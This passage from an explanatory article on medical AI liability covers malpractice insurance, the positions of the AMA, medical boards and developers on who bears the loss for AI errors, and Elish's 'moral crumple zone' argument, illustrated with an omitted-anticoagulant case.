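Outside medicine, the legal trend may be less favourable to developers. The communication researcher Martin Hilbert told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama decision went against the trend he describes. Neither a settlement nor a trial court's early ruling binds other courts.

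### How insurers are responding

A physician's malpractice policy usually covers negligent care, and may cover an error that began with a model even if the policy doesn't mention AI. Price advises physicians to ask their insurers how they cover medical AI, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. A policy might exclude the loss if the physician used an unapproved chatbot or let an agent act without review.

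General business insurance is becoming more restrictive about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Without insurance, a small developer may be unable to pay a large award to an injured patient.

Other companies have started to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs badly. Doctronic said in January 2026 that it had obtained malpractice insurance for its prescription chatbot. An insurer that pays for mistakes has a reason to ask for error rates before setting a price, which could give hospitals some of the information that regulators no longer require.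 But insurers so far have few claims from which to estimate the risk.

### Who should carry the loss

Professional regulators place most of the responsibility on the clinician. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, advised that physicians who choose to use AI are accountable for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It said they should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected the advice. Britain's General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI, and the organisations that defend British doctors against claims tell them to check AI-written notes carefully.

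There are good reasons to hold the physician responsible. Patients know who treated them, a physician who expects to answer for a summary has a reason to read it, and a regulator of physicians has no power over a software company. But this assumes that the physician chose the tool and could check what it did, which isn't always true in a hospital that builds the tool into every record.

The American Medical Association wants responsibility shared more widely. Its issue brief, covered in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. It argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of the system is outside their control. The brief also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts, according to *AMA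 lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

In November the association went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It would hold hospitals, insurers and technology companies responsible for harmful errors that result when they require physicians to use a particular product. One of its examples is a model that uses incomplete laboratory results to make a plausible recommendation that the physician may be unable to verify.

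Much would depend on the words "as intended". If a developer's instructions tell physicians to compare every draft with the full notes, the physician in the anticoagulant case didn't use the tool as intended, and the shield might not cover him. A developer could defeat the reform by writing instructions that nobody has time to follow. A law would work better if it considered how physicians can use the product in practice. The association also represents the physicians it wants to protect. Shielding them would leave some patients without compensation unless those patients could recover it from someone else. The association's proposal for compulsory insurance addresses part of that problem.

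*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups, commenting on the FDA's discussion paper, want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Hospitals generally support making developers monitor their own systems, and they have an interest in this because it would save them work and possibly money. The FDA can impose duties on device makers, but state law mostly decides who compensates an injured patient, and much clinical software isn't a device.

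Developers argue that their products support a professional who makes the final decision, and that hospitals control how their staff use them. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluation and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A developer can reasonably object to paying for a hospital's decision to rush its physicians. That objection is weaker if the developer knew its tool omitted drug instructions and marketed it as a way to save reviewing time.

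Who pays for an injury affects who has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a tool's errors cause three injuries a year, each costing $1 million, and the developer could halve the number by spending $500,000. The fix would save the developer $1.5 million a year if it had to pay for the injuries, but nothing directly if physicians and hospitals paid for them all. Hospitals could in theory demand the safer version, but they would need to know the error rate first. If the developer paid for everything, however, hospitals would have less reason to give physicians time to check the tool's output. Dividing the loss according to what each party could have prevented avoids both problems, though working out the shares makes lawsuits slower and more expensive.

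### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, as physicians fear they will. This protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly manually in confusing conditions. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the situation.

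The evidence on physicians' review of drafts supports much of the comparison. Physicians in the experiments missed most of the errors, and reading the draft alone would not have revealed the missing anticoagulant. The developer chose how the draft looked, and the hospital chose how much time the physician had to review it. A rule that makes the physician solely responsible for such an omission requires him to reliably catch errors that trained colleagues usually miss. The Alabama licence also fits Elish's account, because it protected the developer by assigning the final decision to a doctor.

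The comparison fits less well when the clinician had real control. The discharging physician could have opened the notes, and the medication list was an obvious thing to check for a patient with atrial fibrillation. The Kenyan clinicians who did not act on correct alerts also had a fair chance to prevent harm, so holding them partly responsible would not be scapegoating.

The party that pays compensation may also not be the one that is blamed. In England, the hospital would normally compensate the woman, but the physician could still face a disciplinary investigation and have to live with having signed the summary. The EU's directive makes it easier to recover money from a developer but does not change the professional consequences for physicians.

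Malpractice law could also shield the physician from blame, the reverse of a crumple zone. A court may find that the physician wasn't negligent if it accepts that most competent physicians would have missed the omission. If the woman then can't prove a defect in the software or a failing by the hospital, she bears the cost of the stroke herself.
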